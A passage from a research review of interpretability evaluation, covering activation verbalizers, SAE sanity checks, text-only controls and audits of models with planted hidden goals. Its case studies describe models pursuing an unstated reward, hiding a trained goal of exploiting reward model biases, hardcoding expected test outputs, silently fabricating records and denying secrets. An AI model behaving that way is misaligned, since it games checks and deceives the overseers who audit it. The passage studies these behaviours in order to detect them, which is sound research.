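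Output-based labels can also help with features that never seem to be active. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features from SAEs for Gemma 2 and used the features' effects on the model's output to write prompts that might activate them. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9% of those in the feed-forward parts.

### Editing a verbalizer's description

With an NLA, researchers can choose what to change in an activation by editing its description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and the researchers used the difference d between them as a steering vector. They added it to Claude Opus 4.6's activation h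 at the line break only:

h′ = h + α × |h| × d / |d|

The constant α sets the strength of the push. If h has length 10 and α is 0.5, the added vector has length 5.

In one version, steering changed the end of the couplet from "a starving rabbit" to "a ferocious mouse". At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines made little sense, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

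This experiment supports the claim about the rabbit, but not the rest of the description. Invented phrases such as "Wearing my white jacket" were in both versions, so their effects largely cancel out when the two are compared. The result is also evidence that the edited words have their ordinary meaning rather than a private one, because "mouse" moved the model towards mice.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering vector may have made that word more likely whether or not the model had a plan. Steering at other tokens would help to test this. Lindsey and colleagues did so in their earlier study of the same couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activating one for "green" affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.

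Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA for the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the plan, it consistently produced "mouse". The choice of layer may therefore explain some of the failures on Opus 4.6.

### A reward becomes a penalty

In another experiment, the edit didn't contain the new answer. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number.

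The NLA's descriptions at the end of the formula mentioned that even numbers would earn a reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions, averaged the resulting steering vectors and added the average at that one token. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, and all its answers were still numbers. Steering with a random vector had less effect.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a "latent belief" about the situation that preceded Opus's choice of number. Šekrst and Geld object that the steering vector carries the content of the edit, so Opus may respond to it as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that the state influences the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain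 answers. This objection is sound, though asking the steered model other questions about the rule would at least help distinguish a tendency to say odd numbers from information that the model uses more widely.

The random vector control shows that the effect depends on the vector's direction, but not that the vector turned the reward into a penalty. Opus gives odd numbers by default, so a vector that only erased the information about the reward would have the same effect, and a random vector is unlikely to erase that information. A better control would delete the reward from the description without adding a penalty. The rhyme experiment doesn't have this weakness, because erasing "rabbit" would give no reason to expect "mouse".

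The behaviour itself was also fragile. The size of the reward greatly affected how often Opus gave even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public API.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the prompt instead of the activation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses such changes to measure whether tools that read activations help predict a model's behaviour. Its pipeline, CHIVE, looks for unexpected responses to real users' prompts. An AI agent then edits each prompt in several ways to find what causes the response.

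In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function with two inputs, "max" and "min". The function multiplied a random fraction by "max", rounded down and added "min", so a "max" of 10 and a "min" of 2 gave numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly treated "max" as the upper limit in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error.

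The researchers turned these experiments into 1,294 claims about Gemma, each stating that a particular edit would substantially change how often a behaviour occurred. Another model, the predictor, read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also examine Gemma's activations up to five times through an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE with labelled features. Each score below is an AUC, the chance that the predictor ranks a true claim above a false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

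| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool made Gemini's predictions better than the transcript alone did, and the NLA and SAE made them worse. The tools didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. Allowing more examinations of the activations made no improvement, nor did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night looking for better prompts and settings.

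The tools did affect the predictions. In the "max" and "min" case, the NLA described a random integer between those two values, which helped the predictor identify the names as the cause. In another case, Gemma had filled in the name of a streaming channel, "xqc", by copying a default value from an unrelated tool. The predictor judged the claim about this case correctly when it had only the transcript, but after it was given the NLA's descriptions, which were about famous streamers, it wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

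The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript already showed these. The prediction depended on whether one caused the other, and the descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only three of the 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% when the edit changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% when it didn't.

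Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about how a model would behave under other conditions. This might also explain why results on their own test of misleading hints stopped improving early in NLA training. The Dallas case makes the suggestion plausible, because an activation can represent Texas without containing information about what later layers will do with it, which depends on those layers' weights. Karvonen and colleagues also consider it possible that the information is present but current tools fail to extract it.

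Training on the results of such experiments helped more than the tools did. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the predictions improved substantially, even on kinds of prompts that weren't in the training data. But another model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on a model having access to its own internal state. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since used the pipeline to train an observer that predicts how edits affect Qwen3.6-27B.

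CHIVE isn't evidence against experiments like the Dallas one, because its predictor could only read activations. Letting it change them would have come close to giving it the answer. Its results also mostly concern simple behaviours, such as coding mistakes, whose causes are visible in the prompt. A model that is deceiving a grader might have a clearer internal representation of what it is doing.

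Auditors have more reason to worry about claims such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy", from Anthropic's reports on its own models. This claim is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it considered the bypass illegitimate, which is a prediction about how it would behave under different conditions. In their summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools only as "suggestive evidence", and ideally checking them by changing the prompt or the activations.

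Defenders of NLAs often say they are meant to produce hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined this defence using four of the published NLA case studies, including the couplet and the Russian replies. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two Claude models whose training had ended before the NLA paper appeared. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, an auditor with a capable language model will often already have plausible hypotheses and will mainly need help choosing between them. The tools failed to provide that help in CHIVE.

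## Control experiments: untrained networks and readers without access to the activations

The CHIVE results were informative because the researchers also tested predictors that were given only the transcript. Without that comparison, an AUC of 0.81 with an NLA would have looked like a success. An explanation can score well even if it does not depend on anything the target model has learned. The data may contain a pattern that any network would preserve, or the language model that writes the explanation may be able to produce the answer without the activations. A control experiment repeats the test with an untrained target model, or with an explainer that has no access to the activations. If the score barely changes, the original score was poor evidence about the target model.

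### Highlight maps of random networks

The untrained-network control comes from work on saliency maps, or highlight maps, for image models. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made maps for a trained network, replaced its learned weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and made the maps again. If a method shows what the network has learned, its maps should change a great deal.

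Randomising the network's layers changed the maps from plain gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would affect the answer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained network. An outline of a bird is convincing because a bird classifier ought to look at the bird. With some other methods, the bird was still visible after several rounds of randomisation, although the map's positive and negative values no longer matched the original ones.

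The researchers also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise its training pictures, because there is no real connection between pictures and labels to learn. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the input.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the pictures were too simple for this test. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, the maps for a random network and a trained one may both highlight the digit, and the trained network's map would still be correct. They therefore put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a certain group. The maps for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while those for a random network highlighted both photographs. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of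 the test. When a method gives the same explanation for a random network as for a trained one, it may be ignoring the network, or the task may be too easy to reveal a difference.

### Labels for a language model that has learned nothing

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the randomisation test to SAE features. It compared several versions of each of five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

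| Version | Weights of the layers | Starting vector for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomised, vectors kept | Random | Learned |
| Fully randomised | Random | Random, but always the same for a given token |
| Untrained | As they were before training | As it was before training |
| Noise control | Learned | A new random vector at every occurrence |

The random weights had the same mean and variance as the learned weights they replaced. For each version, the researchers trained SAEs on 100 million tokens of web text and drew 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B labelled the features and scored the labels by fuzzing, in which the scorer judges whether the right tokens are marked.

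The trained and randomised versions scored similarly at every model size, and both scored far above the noise control. Among the sample features published for the largest model, sixteen from the trained version had AUCs between 0.63 and 0.99, while five from the early layers of the noise control had AUCs between 0.46 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

A feature from a fully randomised model shows how this can happen. It was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The model had not learned what these names mean, but it always assigned the token "Stark" the same starting vector, so the SAE could find a direction for it. The noise control had no such regularity. The language model that labelled the feature described it as representing people or entities that possess something or have authority over it, a meaning that came from the labelling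 model because the randomised model could not have contained it.

Random layers can preserve this regularity because of simple algebra. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where z lists the feature strengths and the columns of D are their directions. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

After the multiplication, the same few features are present but have new directions. Real layers also contain steps that aren't simple multiplication, but in toy experiments a small random network preserved sparsity and may even have increased it. Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their result comes from structure in the text and how much from the network's architecture.

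One clear difference between the trained and randomised models was how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The measure was entropy, which is zero for a feature that responds to a single token. Entropy increased from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. A feature at layer 20 of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to parts of many surnames, including Dunham and Jolie, and its label still had an AUC of 0.90. Only the trained models had features that were both widely spread and well described by their labels. The average score doesn't show this, because single-token features are the easiest to label.

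Heap and colleagues' result shows that a high average label score isn't enough to establish that an SAE has found learned features in a trained model. They don't claim that SAEs fail to find such features. The scores also failed to reflect poor reconstruction, since SAEs with very few features reconstructed the activations much less well than larger ones, but their labels scored about the same.

Other checks separate trained from random models better. *SAEBench* (2025) repeated the comparison on one layer of Pythia-1B with measures based on known concepts, such as whether a few features can classify texts. The trained model did much better on most of these, but only slightly better on label scores. The random model scored higher on one measure, which tests whether removing the features for one concept leaves others intact. These measures were meant for comparing SAEs on the same model, so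 differences between two models are hard to interpret.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high detection scores for a GPT-2 with random weights, but the features didn't recur when the researchers retrained the SAE from a different random start. Recurrence is a useful extra requirement, although some features of trained models don't recur either.

### Random parts in the SAE itself

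In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the target model unchanged and restricted what the SAE could learn. In one version, the feature directions were random and never changed. In another, the encoder weights that determine when each feature is active were random. In a third, the feature directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

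On Gemma 2 2B, the third version did almost as well as an ordinary SAE. A judge that had read the labels could tell passages that activated a feature from passages that didn't with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for the ordinary SAE. Swapping features to edit facts, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan, worked about equally well with both. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

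Even with the limit of 0.8, the third version could have learned a good deal. If a feature's random starting direction r is perpendicular to a meaningful direction f, the SAE can move the feature to 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a cosine of 0.6 with f, whereas two random directions in a space this large have a cosine close to zero. The versions with fully random parts are a better control, and they did worse. One set of ordinary SAEs explained 85% of the variance in the activations, compared with 58–60% for the fully random versions. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7, but this still shows that some good labels will turn up by chance in a dictionary of more than 70,000 features.

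### A reader that has only the text

The natural control for a verbalizer is a language model that answers the same questions from the source text, without the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison for Patchscopes and LatentQA in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They use "privileged information" to mean information available from the target model's internal state but not from its inputs and outputs.

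The experiment used six kinds of question from earlier evaluations of these methods: a country's currency, the country a food comes from, an athlete's sport, an athlete's position, the company behind a product and the constellation of a star. For example, the target model processes a text about the United States, and the reader has to answer "dollar". The target model and the reader were copies of the same model, although the LatentQA reader had further training. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the six kinds.

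| Reader | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LatentQA, activations for every token | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, one activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Results for single questions were more mixed. With Llama, LatentQA did better on athletes' positions (0.66 against 0.59) and worse on foods (0.45 against 0.58). Overall, the activations gave the readers no advantage. Earlier comparisons with linear probes couldn't have revealed this, because a probe, unlike a language model, can't recognise "United States" in an activation and supply "dollar" from memory.

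Li and colleagues then tested whether the activations contain enough of the text for a reader to work this way. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the source text from the activations at layer 15, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. With reconstructions from all tokens' activations, Llama answered correctly 64% of the time on average, the same as LatentQA. This shows that reconstructing the text is enough to reach LatentQA's score, though it doesn't prove that LatentQA does so internally.

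### Facts that only one of the models knows

A reader can't use its own knowledge to supply facts it was never taught. Li and colleagues therefore invented people, wrote biographies and interviews about them, and trained the target model on these texts. Each person had a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. In the original version, the attributes fitted the person's name, so someone could guess the country from it. The shuffled version broke this connection, and the fantasy version used made-up countries, foods and so on. The scores below are averages over the six attributes for Llama.

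| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LatentQA named the right country 72% of the time in the original version and 3% in the shuffled one. When it read activations from the model that had learned only the shuffled facts, its answers still matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, so it was evidently guessing from the names. Patchscopes still had some success with sports and games, probably because it produces one answer for each layer and is scored as right if any of them is correct.

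The zeros for the fantasy version are less conclusive than they look, because the activations may not have contained the facts in a readable form. On a larger set of fantasy people, with at most ten options for each attribute, a linear probe averaged only 25% accuracy.

In another experiment, which avoids this problem, Li and colleagues trained the reader on the fantasy facts too. They then applied the reader to two target models, only one of which had been trained on those facts.

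| Target model | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the facts | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Doesn't know the facts | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The readers gave as many correct answers about a model that had learned none of the answers as about one that had learned them all. The correct answers can't have come from the first model, so the similar score for the second is no evidence that the readers were getting information from it. For an auditor, this is the most worrying result in the paper, because a reader could attribute what it already learned in its own training to a model that never learned it.

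The experiments used models with about eight billion parameters and didn't include activation oracles or NLAs, which need the same control.

### Whether a model explains itself best

If readers depend so much on what they already know, the best reader for a model might be a copy of that model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, a different group, tested this idea with three tasks whose answers other methods can supply:

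- **Features:** say what kind of text activates a given SAE feature.
- **Swapped activations:** predict whether the model's answer will change, and to what, if researchers copy in an activation from another prompt. For example, the model completes a sentence about the capital Paris with an activation from one about Rome.
- **Hints:** predict whether the answer to a multiple-choice question will change if the researchers remove a hint such as "Hint: B".

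For the first task, several models were trained to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B, using existing labels from Neuronpedia. They were then tested on new features and on ordinary activations, which they had not seen in training. The maximum for both scores is 100.

| Explainer | New features, judged against existing labels | Ordinary activations, scored by simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target model) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
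| Llama 3 8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, activations aligned in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, not aligned in advance | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| SelfIE, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Copying the label of the most similar training feature is a useful control because it needs no understanding of the model. On ordinary activations, it beat both Qwen and the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

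Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals, but their results on this task fit a weaker claim better. The target model's predecessor explained it as well as it explained itself, and the larger Llama improved greatly when the researchers first trained a linear map between the two models' activations. The advantage therefore seems to come from having a similar activation space, which the researchers also identify as a good predictor of performance. A model did need less training data to explain its own features. After training on less than 1% of the features, Llama reached 71% of its final score on new features, compared with 35% for Qwen.

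The other two tasks better support the idea of self-knowledge. The target model here was Qwen3-8B, and the table shows how often each explainer got the whole prediction right.

| Explainer | Swapped activations | Hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, no training to explain | 5% | 9% |

In the hint task, the explainer reads only the question and the hint, so a mismatch between activation spaces can't explain Llama's lower score. A likely reason is that Qwen, after training, still tends to choose the answer the original Qwen would have chosen without the hint. In CHIVE, by contrast, a second model trained on the same data predicted the first one's behaviour equally well. The CHIVE predictions covered many kinds of edit and behaviour, so knowing the target model's likely answer to a quiz question may be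 less useful there.

With a good adapter, readers from other model families have also done nearly as well as self-explanation. Li and colleagues found that without one, Ministral could hardly read Llama's activations, scoring between 0 and 0.20 on the six kinds of factual question. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, a reader based on Qwen3-4B had a word-overlap score of 0.274 on Llama's activations, against 0.286 for a reader based on Llama itself. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, the gap was larger at first, 0.39 for Qwen3-4B against 0.46 for Llama, but it closed after four rounds of preference training, with scores of 0.62 and 0.61.

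These results don't contradict the hint experiment, because the tasks are different. The cross-model readers were asked what a short text was about, and someone with the text could answer every question without knowing how the target model behaves. Predicting what a model would do without a hint depends on that particular model, and a copy of it has had the clearest advantage on this task.

### What a text-only reader can refute

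A model computes its activations from the text, so anything the text makes obvious may well be in the activations too. In the example of the tenant who asks about a deposit, a text-only reader will report that the writer is a student. If a verbalizer reports the same from the activation, it may still be right that the model represents the writer as a student at that point.

If a reader without access to the activations scores as well as the verbalizer, the verbalizer's score isn't evidence that it has revealed anything beyond the text. An auditor normally has the text, and so could skip the verbalizer.

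A tie also does not prove that the verbalizer did not use the activation. The two readers may have reached the same answers in different ways, and the text-only reader had an easier task because it had the full text. Researchers can test whether the verbalizer uses the activation by substituting one from a different text and checking whether the answer changes accordingly, as Denamganaï did to set the floor in the line-up test. A verbalizer can pass this check and still give the auditor no new information, since the activation may contain only what the text says.

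The most informative cases are therefore those where the text doesn't settle the answer. Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs to which the target model and the verbalizer would respond differently, then checking whether the verbalizer's answer changes when it receives the target model's activations. Researchers could also use two target models that respond differently to the same message. A reader that has only the message and doesn't know which model it is describing can't tell the two apart, so on average it can be right at most half the time. A verbalizer that does better must be getting information from the activations. Some verbalizers have done this with models that researchers trained to hide a fact.

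## Tests on models whose hidden content is known

Researchers can test explanations against a known answer by putting content into a model themselves. They train the model on a fact, function or goal, usually train it to deny having this content, and then check whether an explanation of its internal state reveals the content. This way, they don't have to judge an explanation by how well it fits the text. They still don't know exactly how the model stores the content, or whether content that develops in ordinary training would be as easy to find.

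### Functions and neurons with known answers

The simplest tests don't need a trained target model. For *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) wrote more than 2,000 small functions that imitate parts of a network. One returns a country's capital, or "undefined" if the country is in South America. A language model agent chose inputs, ran the function on them and described what the function did.

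The agent wrote some of its descriptions as code, which the researchers ran and compared with the original function. It wrote others in words, and a second model read each of these and picked the matching example from a set of three, so guessing would score 0.33. The table shows GPT-4's success rates.

| Type of function | Form of description | Agent choosing its own inputs | Fixed examples only | Agent starting from the examples |
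|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Code | 0.33 | | |
| Strings of letters | Code | 0.23 | | |
| Strings of letters | Words | 0.82 | | |
| Concepts, such as road transport | Words | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Facts, such as capitals | Words | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

Because the two rows for strings cover the same functions, much of the gap between 0.23 and 0.82 reflects how lenient the test in words is. Overall, the agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It tended to find the general rule and miss the exceptions. It also began by testing common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to arachnids. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer agents would probably do better, but missing a rare exception is a serious error for an auditor.

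The paper on MAIA, the agent that experiments on image models, describes a test on 85 artificial neurons built from a program that finds named objects in pictures. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to a concept only in the presence of another, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges compared pairs of descriptions with the true answer, and preferred MAIA's to those of the older MILAN system 73% of the time and to those of human experts 53% of the time. Each artificial neuron has a role that someone can name in a few words, which may not be true of a real one.

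### Secret words and injected concepts

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word, a different one for each copy, without ever saying it or confirming a correct guess. The word never appeared in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints. The researchers then searched the activations at layer 32 for the word while the model was giving hints. The table shows the share of models for which each method found the word at least once in ten attempts.

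| Method | Models |
|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% |
| Logit lens, top word | 35% |
| SAE, top feature | 35% |
| SAE, top five features | 55% |
| Starting the model's reply with a phrase such as "My secret word is", after three turns of the game | 70% |
| Logit lens, top five words | 75% |
| Another language model guessing from the hints | 95% |

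The most successful method used only the hints, so these models can't show that a tool reveals more than the text does. They are still useful for comparing tools.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, added two less obvious secrets. One model gave advice that assumed the user was a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denied knowing the user's gender. Another followed an instruction written in Base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits, and refused to reveal the instruction. A small language model, acting as the auditor, guessed the secret with or without a tool's output.

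On ordinary prompts, the logit lens and SAEs improved the auditor's guesses in most cases. As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the original models, before their secret training. Those readings didn't help, except slightly with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. This is good evidence that the useful information came from the secret training and not from the auditor's general knowledge.

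Even so, a method that needs no activations did better. When the researchers started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue, the auditor identified the gender or the instruction more than 90% of the time. The interpretability tools worked less well when the auditor asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse such a question without using the secret, so its activations may not contain it. Auditors should therefore read activations while the model is doing something that depends on the suspected secret.

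Researchers can also add a concept to a model's activations, without any training, and ask the model what it notices. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025). At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. A steering vector for bread might make a model say "bread" whether or not the model can monitor its own state, so the claim that something has been injected is more interesting than the concept named. Because there were no false alarms, such a claim is informative in this setting, but with a success rate of about 20%, the lack of a claim is only weak evidence that nothing was injected.

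### A hidden goal in Claude Haiku 3.5

A hidden goal is harder to identify than a word, because an auditor has to connect many odd behaviours to one cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs on a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden goal was to exploit errors in the reward model, the model that scores replies during training.

The variant first learned from synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the variant to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

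An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the variant and wrote a report. To succeed, it had to establish that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented biases of reward models. In an earlier contest between four human teams, only the three with access to the training data succeeded. Previous agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the synthetic documents, but not with one trained on other text. An SAE trained on those incriminating documents may just be an indirect way to search them, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both their NLA and their SAE on generic text.

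Without access to the training data, agents with the NLA found the root cause in 12–15% of runs, according to Anthropic, compared with less than 3% for agents without it. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and this appeared in the NLA's descriptions as a known reward model bias. SAEs didn't reliably help in any condition. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward model bias.

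The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data, but not those that could search only the first-stage documents. Those agents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found, so it mainly helped them connect those behaviours.

The result depended on which layer the NLA read. The successful NLA read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier research on the same variant had found a feature for reward model bias. NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through, the depth the researchers used for their other Claude NLAs, often mentioned particular biases but never the concept that linked them. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would have no earlier research to draw on when choosing a layer, and could easily miss a hidden goal.

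The researchers initialised the NLA from the variant, as they would in a real audit. Both halves of the NLA therefore started with whatever the variant had learned from the synthetic documents, even though the NLA's own training text included none of those documents. The verbalizer might have detected the chocolate recipe and added the Oxford paper from what it had already learned. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes the same problem with Chinese models that lie about politically sensitive topics. The oracle was made from Qwen and had already learned the censored facts, and it answered more readily when it received no activations.

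Memory alone probably doesn't explain the Haiku result. If it did, the NLAs for the later layer should have mentioned reward models too, assuming they also started from the variant. A direct test would feed activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 to the same NLA and count how often it still mentioned the biases.

The description's source matters less for this audit's question than it would for others. Because the verbalizer began as a copy of the variant, even a description from the verbalizer's memory would be evidence that the variant contained information about the biases, though not that this information was active when the variant wrote the recipe.

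### Which tools help an investigating agent

The Haiku audit involved one model and one goal, whereas *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, planted in one of four ways. The behaviours included constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and invented citations about AI safety. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could always chat with the target model, and usually had one additional tool. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran each combination of target and tool 16 times.

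| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply the agent has started, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
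| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only text. Among the tools that use activations, activation oracles and another kind of steering did best, each beating ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and SAEs helped little. The comparison didn't include NLAs.

Reading activations sometimes made a large difference. One target was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one version of this target, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. The SAE's features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. However, the agent found the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two text-based tools.

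Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without helping the agent. One target cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-continuation tool, agents never used it. Some tools misled the agents. Targets steered towards honesty often produced false confessions, and the agents investigated those instead.

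These failures make the success rates a poor measure of whether a tool's output is faithful. A better investigator than Haiku 4.5 might learn more from the same SAE features. For someone planning an audit, though, the rates are more relevant than a tool's accuracy alone.

### What an NLA reveals about Qwen

Bazzani and Mossing built tests around things that Qwen3-8B does without special training. The first test covered attributes that a model might use to predict text but can't or won't report: the age group of a blog's author, the period a passage of prose dates from, and the native language of someone writing in English. They removed documents that gave the answer away. Qwen then guessed each attribute under 32 wordings of the question, once from the document and once from an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations at four to eight random points.

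Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording. This is better evidence than most tests of verbalizers provide, because the baseline is the same model reading the full text. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor who had Opus wouldn't have needed the NLA.

Qwen's improvement could mean that its activations contain a judgement about the writer that it doesn't express in chat, or that the verbalizer has become better than Qwen at making such judgements. The verbalizer could have learned this from its warm start, which used analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model. Training another copy of Qwen to write those analyses from the text, without activations, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

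The next test concerned misleading hints. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the right option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When Qwen got this last question wrong, they repeated it without the square. They counted the hint as the cause of the error if Qwen had chosen the marked option but answered correctly without the square, and did not if it gave the same wrong answer both times. They collected 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty. Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to tell the two kinds apart using the NLA's description of the last square.

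Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar set of questions, but asked only whether the squares marked right or wrong answers, which is a fact about the text. It proved harder to recover how the square affected Qwen's behaviour, that is, whether Qwen would have answered differently without it. Performance on this harder test improved early in training, but neither more training nor a better NLA design raised it further.

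For the test of silent fabrication, Bazzani and Mossing wrote 62 clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken or information was missing. They kept the cases in which Qwen reliably made up a record or status without admitting it. The NLA's descriptions sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that Qwen represented the information as false. "Mock" could also mean that Qwen had noticed it was in an artificial scenario, but this is less likely because the same procedure flagged only about 1% of transcripts without fabrication. The results varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare NLAs.

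### More layers, and the effect of longer training

Bazzani and Mossing also found that the standard NLA could miss information at other layers. It read layer 24, but for six models with secret words, it revealed the word more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer. When they injected a concept at layer 12, the NLA named it more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24. They therefore trained an NLA that receives activations from layers 8 to 35 together but still reconstructs only layer 24. It was better at finding those secret words and injected concepts, and about as good or better on the other tests.

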